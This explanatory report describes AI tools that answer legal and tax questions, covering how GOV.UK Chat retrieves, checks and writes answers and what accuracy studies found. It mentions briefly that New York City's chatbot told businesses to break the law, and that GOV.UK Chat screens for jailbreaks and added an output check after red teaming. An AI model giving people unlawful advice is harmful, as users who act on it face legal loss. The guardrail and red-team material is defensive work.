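# AI tools that answer legal and regulatory questions: information aid, legal advice and the risk of over-reliance

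## What these tools are, who uses them and the terms needed

A legal question-answering tool is any AI system that answers questions about law or regulation in ordinary language. These tools include general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, research products that legal publishers sell to lawyers, and assistants that governments run for the public. They all produce fluent answers, but the material behind those answers differs considerably between tools, and a reader cannot judge it from the wording alone.

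A tenant in the UK typed into a chatbot, "My landlord is claiming for all of my deposit", and then, "What do i do?" The legal charity JUSTICE published these messages in *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), which includes extracts from conversations that members of the public had shared with the charity's researchers.

A general chatbot would answer a tenant's legal question with a large language model ("model" for short), a system that learns from large amounts of text and then generates answers word by word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the training with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first the model fills the gap more or less at random, but after training on many sentences it favours likely words such as "right" or "around". More than one word usually fits, so some randomness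 remains, and two tenants who ask the same question can get different answers.

OpenAI trains its models on openly accessible internet pages, on material from partner companies, and on what users, human trainers and researchers supply. It does not knowingly collect from sites behind paywalls. This leaves a gap in legal material, because publishers keep much of the best commentary and annotated case reports behind paywalls. ChatGPT can also search the web, sometimes without a request from the user. For a question about deposits, it may find the current government page or an old blog post. OpenAI warns in *Searching the web with ChatGPT* that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and tells users to open the source and check. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) cautions judges in England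 and Wales that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases, and that their account of the law often relies on American and historic material. Web search weakens the first of those points, since a chatbot can now fetch an Act from an official site, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

A specialist research product is built on a publisher's own collection. LexisNexis says *Lexis+ with Protégé* (called Lexis+ AI until early 2026) includes primary law, secondary sources that only its subscribers can read, practical guidance, and a service that checks whether a cited case still stands. Its rival Thomson Reuters (2026) brought CoCounsel Legal to the UK in January 2026, with research in its Westlaw and Practical Law databases. Both descriptions come from the vendors. The boundary with general chatbots is also less firm than the marketing suggests, because the LexisNexis product has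 a "General AI" mode in which lawyers can use models from OpenAI and Anthropic and bring in live web pages. A tenant would rarely come across either product except through a lawyer.

Official assistants draw on what the government has already published. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) announced GOV.UK Chat in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). It answers from official guidance and "does not attempt to provide advice". New York City also had an official chatbot, but had taken it offline by February 2026, after reporters found it was telling businesses to break the law, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

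### The layers of law behind the answer

A correct answer to the tenant would have to rest first on statute, the text that a legislature enacts. Under section 213 of the *Housing Act 2004*, a landlord who takes a deposit on a shorthold tenancy must deal with it under an authorised scheme and meet that scheme's initial requirements within 30 days. An older official copy of the section prints the "30" in square brackets, which mark a later amendment. On 1 May 2026 most private assured shorthold tenancies in England became assured periodic tenancies, and the Renters' Rights Act 2025 carried the deposit rules over to the new type, as the housing charity Shelter explains in *Tenancy deposit protection*. Many older web pages about deposits still describe the old tenancy, and a model trained on them can easily repeat the outdated description.

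Regulations are detailed rules that ministers make under powers an Act gives them. For example, the Housing (Tenancy Deposits) (Prescribed Information) Order 2007 lists what a landlord must tell a tenant after receiving a deposit.

Statutes and regulations leave gaps and ambiguities, which courts settle in case law. A court's judgment is an authoritative interpretation, a reading of the law that binds others because of who gave it and by what procedure. Many small points have no such interpretation. For example, Shelter's *Tenancy deposit protection prescribed information* (2025) covers a detail about joint tenants on which the deposit schemes' rules offer some guidance but "there is no binding court decision". No database holds a settled answer to that question, so a correct reply would have to report that the point is open.

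Official guidance is a public body's explanation of the law. It may simplify, and it usually does not bind the courts. The simplification shows up clearly in the deposit rules. A tenant who reads the government's page, *Tenancy deposit protection*, learns that if the landlord has not used a scheme, the court "may decide" that the tenant need not leave when the tenancy ends. Shelter's version, written for professionals and footnoted to the statute, is longer and less comfortable:

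- The court cannot order the tenant out while the deposit is unprotected, unless the landlord relies on one of two antisocial behaviour grounds.
- The landlord can remove the obstacle by protecting the deposit late, or by returning it.
- The restriction does not cover certain assured tenancies that began before 1 May 2026.

The government's sentence is a fair summary for most readers, but it could badly mislead a tenant whose landlord protects the deposit the week before the hearing. An assistant that relies only on guidance has only this summary to draw on.

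All of this is still legal information, meaning what the law or official guidance says in general. Legal advice is a view on what the law means for a particular person's facts, or on what that person should do. The government's page gives information when it lists the conditions for getting a deposit back, which are keeping to the agreement, doing no damage and paying the rent and bills. Whether this landlord may keep this deposit depends on the agreement, the state of the flat and what each side can prove. It also depends on the country, because Scotland and Northern Ireland run separate schemes, and the tenant did not at first say where the flat is. The scheme's free dispute service might be the sensible next step, but even suggesting it involves a judgement about the tenant's position, because both sides have to agree to use it and its decision is final. The same page includes an instruction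 to get legal advice before applying to court. The legal test for separating information from advice varies between jurisdictions.

### Terms for errors and for reliance

Most tools that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which the system first finds relevant documents and the model then writes an answer from them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of commercial legal research products, liken this to working "open-book". Their example is the year the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, its ruling against school segregation. A model on its own produces a year based on its training, which is probably good enough for a famous case and risky for an obscure one. A RAG system looks up the case and gives the model the record before it writes.

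A hallucination is an output presented as fact that is false or unsupported. Many people use the word only for invented cases, so when LexisNexis once advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", a reader could take this to promise only that every linked case exists. Magesh and colleagues count as hallucinated any response that contains incorrect information or falsely asserts that a source supports a statement. Their definition also covers misgrounded citations, where the source is real but does not support the statement it is cited for. This error is harder to spot than an invented case because the link works. Finding it requires verification, which means checking in the primary source that the text exists, says what the answer claims, is in force and applies.

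Over-reliance means accepting an AI answer when it is wrong. Researchers can measure it as the share of wrong answers that users follow, so a person who sees ten wrong answers and acts on four has an over-reliance rate of 40%. Under-reliance, which means rejecting an answer that is right, can also cause harm. For example, a tenant who dismisses a correct answer about the free dispute service may pay a court fee unnecessarily. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is something people do, whereas trust is a state of mind. A person can therefore rely on an answer without fully trusting it, as when a lawyer with a deadline in an hour pastes in a citation they half suspect is wrong.

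Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. The EU's AI Act uses the term more loosely, for the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a high-risk system's output (European Commission, *Article 14*), which nearly equates the bias with the behaviour. Separating the two is more useful because over-reliance has several possible explanations, and a remedy for one may do little about the others. Ibrahim and colleagues include automation bias among these explanations, along with lack of time, confident phrasing and interfaces that make checking feel unnecessary.

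### Who uses the tools

Lawyers took up these tools quickly. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of Texas attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. They use it most often for legal research. Of these users, 63% use ChatGPT and 30% use Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular product made for lawyers. Since lawyers use general chatbots as the public does, a study of specialist products alone would miss much of how lawyers use AI.

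The best evidence on public use comes from a UK survey by JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group on administrative justice. Between December 2025 and January 2026 they questioned 3,287 people through Prolific, an online research panel, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those (16.3%) had used an AI chatbot for help, information or advice about it. Among people with a recent problem, 26% of 18-to-24-year-olds had used one, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Users were also more likely to be male and in work.

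Only 6% of the chatbot's users, about 14 people, relied on it alone. Users consulted 3.7 sources on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute, so they looked in more places even if the chatbot accounts for one of the 3.7. They were somewhat more likely than non-users to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline, but less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% compared with 44.6%).

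Younger people may use solicitors less because they have smaller disputes or less money, so that last gap doesn't show that chatbots are taking work from solicitors. JUSTICE thinks the tools supplement other help, which fits the 3.7 sources better. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warn that a chatbot may be the only source of advice for some litigants without a lawyer. This can be true alongside the 6%, since most disputes never reach a judge and the people who end up in court alone are a different group.

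An online panel will also under-represent people who are rarely online, so 16.3% is probably too high for the whole population. Omitting AI-written search summaries has the opposite effect. Three-quarters of online adults in the UK read these summaries at least sometimes, according to figures from the communications regulator Ofcom quoted by GDS. Someone who searched for "landlord keeping deposit" and read the summary at the top of the page got an AI answer to a legal question, but might well tell a survey that they had never used a chatbot for one.

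The researchers asked the 233 users to share their conversations, and 77 did. Because people chose what to share, the conversations show the range of requests but not how common each one is among users in general. Consumer disputes, housing and employment came up often. The most common requests were direct questions about rights and options, and questions about procedure. The Law Gazette quotes one person who wanted to know how to address the magistrates. People also often asked for help with drafting. Some wanted a complaint made "more impactful" or friendlier, and others wanted the whole letter written. One person, who had been contacted by a bailiff over council tax on a former home, asked for a script to read out on the phone.

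Several users already had lawyers and used the chatbot to understand or check their lawyers' work. One pasted in an email from their solicitor and asked for it in "normal person language". Another was unimpressed that a conveyancing solicitor had verified a building's height on Google Maps. Many users wanted reassurance as much as legal information, and said they were frightened of court or worried about losing their job. One asked the chatbot whether it agreed that they had a medical negligence claim.

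JUSTICE did not assess the quality of the chatbots' replies, and does not yet know whether people acted on them or how their disputes turned out. Follow-up interviews are the next step. The closest thing to evidence of an effect is a 30% rise in quarterly County Court claims between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, but JUSTICE describes this only as a correlation, and recovery from the pandemic could explain some of it.

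Almost everything in these conversations goes beyond information into legal advice. One user told the chatbot to act as a senior family law solicitor and give "tactical, procedural, and practical advice". The tenant who wrote "What do i do?" was also asking for advice. This raises the questions of what standing a reply has when no court or public body gave it and no lawyer has looked at the facts, and how far readers, including lawyers, trust it more than that standing justifies.

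## How a system produces a legal answer and where errors enter

A general chatbot can answer the tenant's question about the deposit without looking anything up, and it will often be right if the rule is much discussed. But its training data mixed old law with new and English law with Ohio law, and the model has no separate record of which text is in force where the tenant lives. It generates citations the same way it generates the rest of the answer, one likely word at a time. When Magesh and colleagues put legal questions to GPT-4 in 2024 with no documents to consult, one of its answers included a statutory provision that does not exist. Models have improved greatly since then, but a model working from training alone still has nothing to check a citation against.

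Web search makes a model less likely to invent an answer, but the quality of the answer then depends on what the search finds. For *Can you trust AI?*, published in November 2025, the UK consumer group Which? asked six general AI tools 40 everyday questions. Some answers linked to unscrupulous tax reclaim services, according to MLex's *Meta AI, ChatGPT among AI chatbots giving risky advice* (2025). Others did not make clear that some legal and financial rules differ between parts of the UK, according to UKTN's *Consumer group warns against trusting AI financial advice* (2025), so a reader in Scotland could mistake an English rule for their own. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, has since tested 11 models with *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which contains 22,066 questions and answers based on GOV.UK pages. The ODI concluded that models need to prioritise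 authoritative government sources over other information.

### Building the collection

The Government Digital Service (GDS) runs GOV.UK Chat in the GOV.UK phone app. One of Anthropic's Claude models writes the answers, but GDS chooses the text the model is given and does not use the open web. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described the tool as experimental in August.

GDS makes most of that choice before anyone asks a question. *GOV.UK Chat*, a technical record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, reports that the site has over 700,000 pages, of which about 100,000 remain after filtering. The filter uses each document's metadata, such as its type, to remove whole documents that are likely to contain personal data or are poorly suited to a chatbot. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), an account of the engineering,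 GDS says it also uses metadata to favour authoritative and up-to-date sources.

Anything the filter leaves out cannot reach the user through retrieval, however well the later steps work. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, publishes its internal manuals on GOV.UK, and they are far more detailed than its pages for the public. The chatbot uses general guidance and not those manuals, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). There is a good reason to leave the manuals out, since they are written for tax officers and would confuse most people, but an exception that appears only in a manual will be missing from the answer.

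Unlike training, the collection keeps up with changes. GDS's *Message Queue consumption* explains that whenever a department publishes or edits a page, the publishing system sends a message and the chatbot's index updates. A withdrawn page drops out of the index. This removes much of the risk of repealed or outdated text, provided that somebody has updated or withdrawn the page. If the law changes on a Friday and the department rewrites its guidance the following Wednesday, the chatbot will be wrong in between. The system also has a small technical gap. When an update fails for a reason the developers did not anticipate, the system discards the message without retrying, so the old text could stay searchable until someone fixes the fault.

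Some old pages are meant to stay online. HMRC issues its helpsheet on tax relief for gifts in yearly editions, and GOV.UK carries both *HS295 Relief for gifts and similar transactions (2021)* and the 2023 edition. The 2021 edition is right for someone sorting out that year's tax but may be wrong for anyone else. If an index includes both, the system has to work out which year a question is about, often without the user having said.

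Next, GDS splits the pages at their headings into chunks. In October 2025 there were roughly 700,000 chunks, or about seven to a page. Each chunk comes with the headings above it and a description of its page, which show the model where the passage came from. Smaller chunks make the search more precise, because a long page on tenancies may have only one paragraph about deposits. But splitting is risky in law, because drafters often put a rule under one heading and its exceptions under another. If the search returns only the rule, the answer will leave out the exceptions but still look complete.

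Judgments are even harder to divide than guidance, because a court may spend pages describing a law before striking it down. Magesh and colleagues report that, in one answer, LexisNexis's tool recited a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*. That case is real and describes the law, but the Missouri Supreme Court held the law unconstitutional in the same decision.

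### Screening and sorting the question

GOV.UK Chat first checks each question for text shaped like a phone number, email address or card number, and rejects the question if it finds any. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes another check, in which a model looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the system into producing something it should not. These checks protect privacy and keep out abuse, but neither looks for legal mistakes in the question.

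A router model then chooses a response strategy for each remaining message from a fixed list, based on what the user seems to want, which might be a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer. GDS wants people who ask for advice to get "a constructive way forward" even though the chatbot will not give the advice itself. "How long does a landlord have to protect a deposit?" is easy to route to guidance, and "What do i do?" is fairly clearly a request for advice. "Do I have to pay this back?" is harder to route because it reads like a factual question, but nobody can answer it without knowing the person's circumstances.

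The chatbot can also ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). GDS added this after its website pilot, where some people got no answer because they phrased questions in ways the system could not answer with confidence. Asking for clarification should help with a question like "Can I claim for my son?", which could concern several benefits. It will not necessarily help when the wording is clear but a fact is missing. A housing adviser would ask the tenant where the flat is, when the tenancy began and whether the landlord used a deposit scheme, because the answer depends on these facts and the tenant usually doesn't know to mention them.

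Errors can also enter when a system carries over facts from an earlier question. GOV.UK Chat uses a person's earlier messages as context so that they can ask follow-up questions. The user guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), recommends clearing the chat before changing the subject to make answers more accurate. Someone who has been asking about a parent's pension and then asks about their own tax could otherwise get an answer that mixes up the two people.

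A question may also contain a mistaken assumption about the law or the facts. Which? tested this by asking AI tools how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", when the allowance for these tax-free savings or investment accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to pay in too much, according to National Technology News' *Which? research finds AI tools giving ‘inaccurate and risky advice’*.

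Retrieval can expose a false premise in a question if the retrieved text contradicts it. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool about a six-year time limit that Congress had since amended, and the tool explained the mistake and cited the current section. But when asked about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool retrieved a real case involving other judges and presented it as one of his. A search engine nearly always returns something, so the model has to detect when the results don't match the question.

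### Finding the passages

GOV.UK Chat tries to search by meaning. An embedding model, Amazon's Titan, converts every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question too, and the system picks the chunks whose vectors are nearest. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A person who writes "heating payment" can therefore find a page about the Winter Fuel Payment, which a search for exact words might miss.

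Similarity scores don't measure the quality of a source, so GDS re-ranks the results. It reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and gave each a weight, so that current and relevant material ranks higher. As an invented example, suppose an old news story scores 0.82 for similarity and a guidance page scores 0.78. If the system multiplies these by weights of 0.5 for news and 1 for guidance, the guidance page ranks first with 0.78, and the news story falls to 0.41. GDS is still working on the re-ranking and has tried other methods, including hybrid search, which usually means combining search by meaning with search by keyword.

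Re-ranking by document type cannot identify which rule governs a particular case. A passage about deposits in England may use almost the same words as one about deposits in Scotland, and a general rule may be worded almost the same as a special rule that displaces it. Magesh and colleagues say a basic difficulty with legal retrieval is that a passage can closely match the question and still not apply, because it covers another place or period or because the user does not meet a condition.

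In one clear example, on abortion law in the United States, LexisNexis's tool gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Instead of citing *Casey*, the tool linked to a later case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described the *Casey* test and which no court had overturned. A lawyer who checked only whether *Reynolds* still stood would have found nothing wrong.

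### Writing the answer

The model now receives the question, the selected chunks and instructions. GDS tells it to base answers only on GOV.UK guidance, to write in the site's style and to cite the content it uses. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the chatbot is supposed to give a partial answer and point to the nearest relevant page.

The DSIT record also mentions an instruction to ignore the model's training data. No model can follow this literally, because its command of English comes from the same training. The instruction can make the model less likely to fill gaps from memory, but it probably works better in some cases than others. Magesh and colleagues suggest that where a general rule conflicts with a special one, the model may have seen so much text about the general rule that it follows its training instead of the passage it was given.

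Retrieval does most to prevent invented authorities at this stage. If the system allows only links to chunks that the search returned, a program can easily catch a fake link by comparing it with the list of those chunks. GDS reports that its changes to the instructions and format have helped the chatbot avoid made-up links. The text around a link is much harder to control. Westlaw's research tool could draw on a vast collection of real law, yet it described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

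A misgrounded citation passes the same comparison because the source exists and the search returned it. In another answer, the Westlaw tool said that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. The Court had held the opposite. Magesh and colleagues also found answers that attributed to a court something a party had argued or done. To catch these errors, someone must open the case and read enough of it to know who is speaking. The tests date from spring 2024 and both vendors have changed their products since, so the examples are better evidence of how such systems can fail than of their current error rate.

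### Checking the draft

Before GOV.UK Chat shows a draft answer to the user, it sends the draft to a model with a list of rules, and the model returns either a pass or the numbers of the rules the draft has broken. GDS decided to add this check in July 2024, after red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had found problems that the developers did not think better instructions could fix. The design note, *Output guardrails* (2024), records the decision to test all the rules in a single model call, which was cheaper and faster than one call per rule. The developers also worried about false positives, where the check blocks a good answer.

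The rules cover matters such as personal data, political rhetoric and help with anything illegal. The DSIT record adds advice, language, tone and "quality", but does not define "quality". A polite, neutral sentence that misstates the tax rules would break none of the more specific rules. GDS measures during development whether answers stick to the retrieved text, and it monitors the live service for quality problems, but that is different from catching a particular error before the user sees it.

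A stricter check could compare each sentence in the draft with the passage it cites, which would catch many cases where the passage doesn't support the sentence. It would rarely catch a missing exception if the search never returned the chunk containing it, because the draft would agree with every passage the checking model was given. It also wouldn't supply a fact that the user left out.

### Three tax questions

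In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the UK public, asked GOV.UK Chat a series of common tax questions. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports on three of the answers: one good, one misleading and one wrong. LITRG saw the answers but not the system's internal records, so any account of which step failed is inference.

The good answer was to a person who had received £5,000 in bank interest and asked whether to file a tax return. The chatbot correctly explained that HMRC's threshold for registering is £10,000 of savings income. It added that other factors might still require a return and described how HMRC collects tax from people who do not file one. Retrieval handles this sort of question well because the user gave a figure for savings income, the guidance has a threshold for it, and the chatbot only had to compare the two and mention that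 other conditions exist.

LITRG's next question began "My pension is £33,000" and asked whether the person had to return their "heating payment", meaning the Winter Fuel Payment. This is a yearly sum for people over state pension age, which HMRC now takes back from most recipients with income above £35,000. The chatbot began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." It then suggested checking whether the person's income was over the threshold and pointed to the correct guidance. LITRG worried that some people would read only the first line.

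The threshold applies to total income, but the question mentioned only a pension. With a £33,000 pension, £2,001 of taxable interest or rent would put the person £1 over the threshold, and they would lose the whole payment, as Tax Adviser points out. "My pension" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a workplace pension alone. In an example in LITRG's *Winter fuel payment charge*, a woman has a workplace pension of £24,000 and a state pension of £12,000. If the £33,000 were only a workplace pension, a state pension of that size would bring the total to £45,000.

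The search probably worked, since the answer mentioned the threshold and led to the right page. The guidance was probably not at fault either. In February 2026, three months before the test, HMRC's *Paying back the Winter Fuel Payment* (2026) applied the threshold to "total personal income". The system more likely failed in handling the question and writing the answer. It could have asked whether the person had any other income, but the question was clearly worded, and a feature meant for ambiguous questions may not have been triggered. The model then seems to have treated the pension as the whole income and put its conclusion before the condition. Opening with "If the pension is your only income" would have fixed most of the problem.

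The answer also passed the final check, which is slightly surprising because a flat "No" about one person's own payment is close to the advice that the check is supposed to filter out. Perhaps the later suggestion to verify the threshold made the answer look like general information.

The chatbot gave a worse answer when LITRG asked whether someone who gave their sister a house would owe capital gains tax, which applies to the increase in an asset's value. It said no capital gains tax would arise, but the law generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax on the increase even though no money has changed hands.

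LITRG's *Capital gains tax on gifts* illustrates how much the relationship matters. In its example, Ted bought a rental property for £200,000, paid £3,500 in fees and stamp duty, and gives it to his wife when it is worth £500,000. His gain for tax purposes is nil because transfers between spouses who live together get special treatment. A gift to a sister does not, so on the same figures it would produce a gain of £296,500 before any allowance or relief. Tax would not always be due, since a relief can cover a house that has been the giver's own home, but the chatbot had no basis for ruling tax out.

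Some passages on GOV.UK could have led the system to a wrong answer. The section "When you do not pay" in HMRC's *Tax when you sell property* states that people do not usually pay tax on gifts to a husband, wife, civil partner or charity. Its wording is close to that of a question about giving a house to a relative and not paying tax, so a search by meaning could easily rank it first. The market value rule comes later on the same page, under "Work out your gain", and splitting the page at headings would put the rule in a different chunk. The whole page may also have ranked lower because it is about selling property, not giving it away. A separate page, *Capital Gains Tax*, sets out the rules for spouses and charities in detail and covers everybody else in one sentence: "The normal rules apply for gifts to others."

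If the search returned only the passage about spouses, the market value rule was already missing when the model began to write. The model should still have given only a partial answer, because a sister is not a spouse. If the search returned both passages, the error occurred in the writing, when the model applied the exception for spouses to a sister. The model may also have drawn on an imprecise generalisation from its training that gifts within a family are tax-free. In any of these cases, a link to the page about spouses would have been a misgrounded citation.

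HMRC's manual gives the market value rule at the start of its introduction to gifts, in *Gifts and Capital Gains Tax*. If the collection had included the manuals, the search might well have found the rule. But including them would also add thousands of technical passages that could crowd out the plain ones, so it is hard to know whether the chatbot would be more accurate overall.

### When the guidance is simpler than the law

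Even a system that finds the right page and follows it exactly can misstate the law, as the government's summary of the deposit rules suggested. The winter fuel guidance has a similar gap. *If your income is over £35,000* begins by saying that HMRC will take the payment back from anyone whose total income is over that amount. It has no exception for people on benefits, although the law does. HMRC's *Winter Fuel Payments charge* (2025) lists five benefits, including pension credit and universal credit, and says that anyone receiving one of them in a set week in September is exempt "regardless of their income".

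The exemption can matter because the benefit test covers one week, while the income test covers the whole tax year. Suppose a woman is on pension credit in September and takes a large taxable sum out of a private pension in January. Her income for the year may well exceed £35,000, but she still owes nothing. A chatbot that followed the public page would tell her that HMRC will take the payment back. The same page mentions that people over the threshold can opt out, so she might give up future payments she was entitled to keep. HMRC's staff manual lists all the exempt benefits, in *Coding*, but the chatbot does not use the manuals.

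Leaving the exemption off the page is defensible, because few people on means-tested benefits have incomes above £35,000 and a page that covered every unusual case would be harder for everyone else to use. Readers of a web page can see that the text is general. A chatbot presents the same sentence as the answer to one person's question, and that person may be one of the unusual cases.

GDS's tests may not reveal this kind of error. To judge factual accuracy, assessors must check every fact in an answer against GOV.UK sources, so the 90% accuracy GDS reports mainly measures agreement with the guidance. An assessor who relied on the page alone would mark the woman's answer as accurate, although some assessors are subject experts who might spot the missing exemption.

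## How often the answers are right

An accuracy figure such as the 90% for GOV.UK Chat depends on what the assessors count as a right answer, and the main tests use different criteria. An answer can contain no false statement but leave out an important exception. It can be complete but cite nothing, or cite an irrelevant case. A system can also decline to answer, which is sensible when it has no good source but unhelpful when the guidance clearly covers the question.

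### What counts as right

Magesh and colleagues first check whether a response is correct, meaning relevant and free of factual errors. A partial answer counts as correct if everything in it is true. They then check the citations. They call a correct response "accurate" if it cites valid authority for its main points and "incomplete" if it has no citations. Refusals are also "incomplete". A response is "hallucinated" if it says something false or cites a source that doesn't support its claim.

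In *VLAIR*, a legal research study that the evaluation company Vals AI published in October 2025, graders award up to three points for accuracy, up to three for authoritativeness (whether the cited sources are relevant and valid) and up to two for appropriateness (whether a lawyer could forward the answer unchanged). Accuracy makes up 50% of the overall score, authoritativeness 40% and appropriateness 10%.

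Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) use a much narrower test in *Who Checks the Citations?* They count a citation as hallucinated only if the case does not exist or its name does not match its reference.

Magesh and colleagues illustrate their categories with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. It does, under *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015). *Miranda v. Arizona* is a real case, but it is about police questioning and doesn't support the answer. The table shows the results of applying all three sets of rules to five possible responses, with full marks for presentation assumed whenever the system attempts an answer.

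| Response | Magesh and colleagues | Vals AI, overall score | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Accurate | 100% | Real citation |
| Yes, citing *Miranda* | Hallucinated | 60% | Real citation |
| Yes, citing nothing | Incomplete | 60% | Nothing to check |
| No, citing nothing | Hallucinated | 10% | Nothing to check |
| Declines to answer | Incomplete | 0% | Nothing to check |

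The *Miranda* answer would do little harm to someone who only wanted to know whether the right exists, but a lawyer who copied it into a court filing would be in trouble. Under the Vals AI rules, a refusal scores slightly lower than a well-presented wrong answer, although for legal questions a refusal seems better. In practice, Vals AI's graders sometimes gave partial marks to a product that explained why it could not answer.

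*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for a stricter standard than any of these, in which a cited authority must be real and relevant and must also support the claim for the right jurisdiction, date and court.

### AI products against lawyers

Large US law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, gave the Vals AI study 200 questions typical of private practice, with reference answers. Three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered them in July 2025. Lawyers from a US firm had two weeks to answer the same questions and could use any research tool that did not use generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people graded each answer, and a third person checked every score of zero.

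The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT and the legal products both averaged 80%, compared with 71% for the lawyers. The legal products had better sources and scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on authoritativeness. ChatGPT beat them on sources only where a question needed the latest information, probably because it searched the open web.

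These percentages are shares of the available marks, not of answers that were right. A product could get 80% for accuracy by answering four questions perfectly and the fifth wrongly, or by making small mistakes in most of its answers. This affects the comparison between lawyers and AI products, because the lawyers had fewer zeros and lost more of their marks for leaving things out. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer and competition law, has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations. The lawyers answered briefly, with little on the exceptions, and scored 18%, while the AI products explained the exceptions and scored between 80% and 100%. The lawyers therefore scored lower partly because they wrote short answers. Seven of the AI products' failures, meanwhile, were technical faults in which the product returned nothing.

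Vals AI also reports that the AI products did better than the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. These figures would put AI about 21 points ahead overall, but its actual lead was between 5 and 9 points, so the overall scores are safer to quote.

Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not drop and there were only 14 such questions. The single-jurisdiction questions were easier than many real ones because each came with an instruction such as "Search California primary law", whereas members of the public often don't know which jurisdiction's law applies to them. The study did not allow follow-up questions, which may have made the products look worse than they would in normal use.

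LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the largest vendors, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not opt in, and that vLex, another large vendor, withdrew before publication. Vals AI lets vendors decline or withdraw, so a company that expects a poor result can keep it private, and the published scores probably overstate how well the industry's products perform. Vals AI also discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers. The study is good evidence that AI products could match lawyers on self-contained research questions by mid-2025, but a firm can't use it to decide whether to trust Westlaw or Lexis.

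### The Stanford test and the vendors' reply

The best-known figures for those two vendors' products are from spring 2024, when Magesh and colleagues tested them with 202 questions. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. A second Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on just over one in six and gave incomplete answers to 62%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without access to documents. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for at least one mistake.

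Magesh and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose. Seventy concerned matters such as overturned cases, new developments and disagreements between federal appeal courts, and another 22 contained a false premise. They wanted to test the vendors' claims that retrieval had more or less eliminated hallucination, and the results clearly refute those claims. They say that 17% to 33% is not an estimate of how often lawyers meet hallucinations in ordinary use.

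In *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had used the wrong product. Ask Practical Law AI searches the company's practice notes, and Thomson Reuters built it to decline questions that those notes do not cover. The objection is fair, and this design explains many of the incomplete answers. But when the researchers got access to the Westlaw tool that Thomson Reuters had recommended, it hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

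Thomson Reuters then said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). This figure and Stanford's could both be right, since customers probably ask many easier questions, but outsiders cannot check the 90% without the data behind it. LexisNexis welcomed the study, announcing in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its product was accurate more than three times as often as its rival's. That ratio holds for Ask Practical Law AI but not for Westlaw.

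No one seems to have updated the 2024 rates by independently testing the vendors' current products, and *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still quotes the old range. The current products still make mistakes. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found false quotations from real cases in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. This single case doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

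### Tests from 2026

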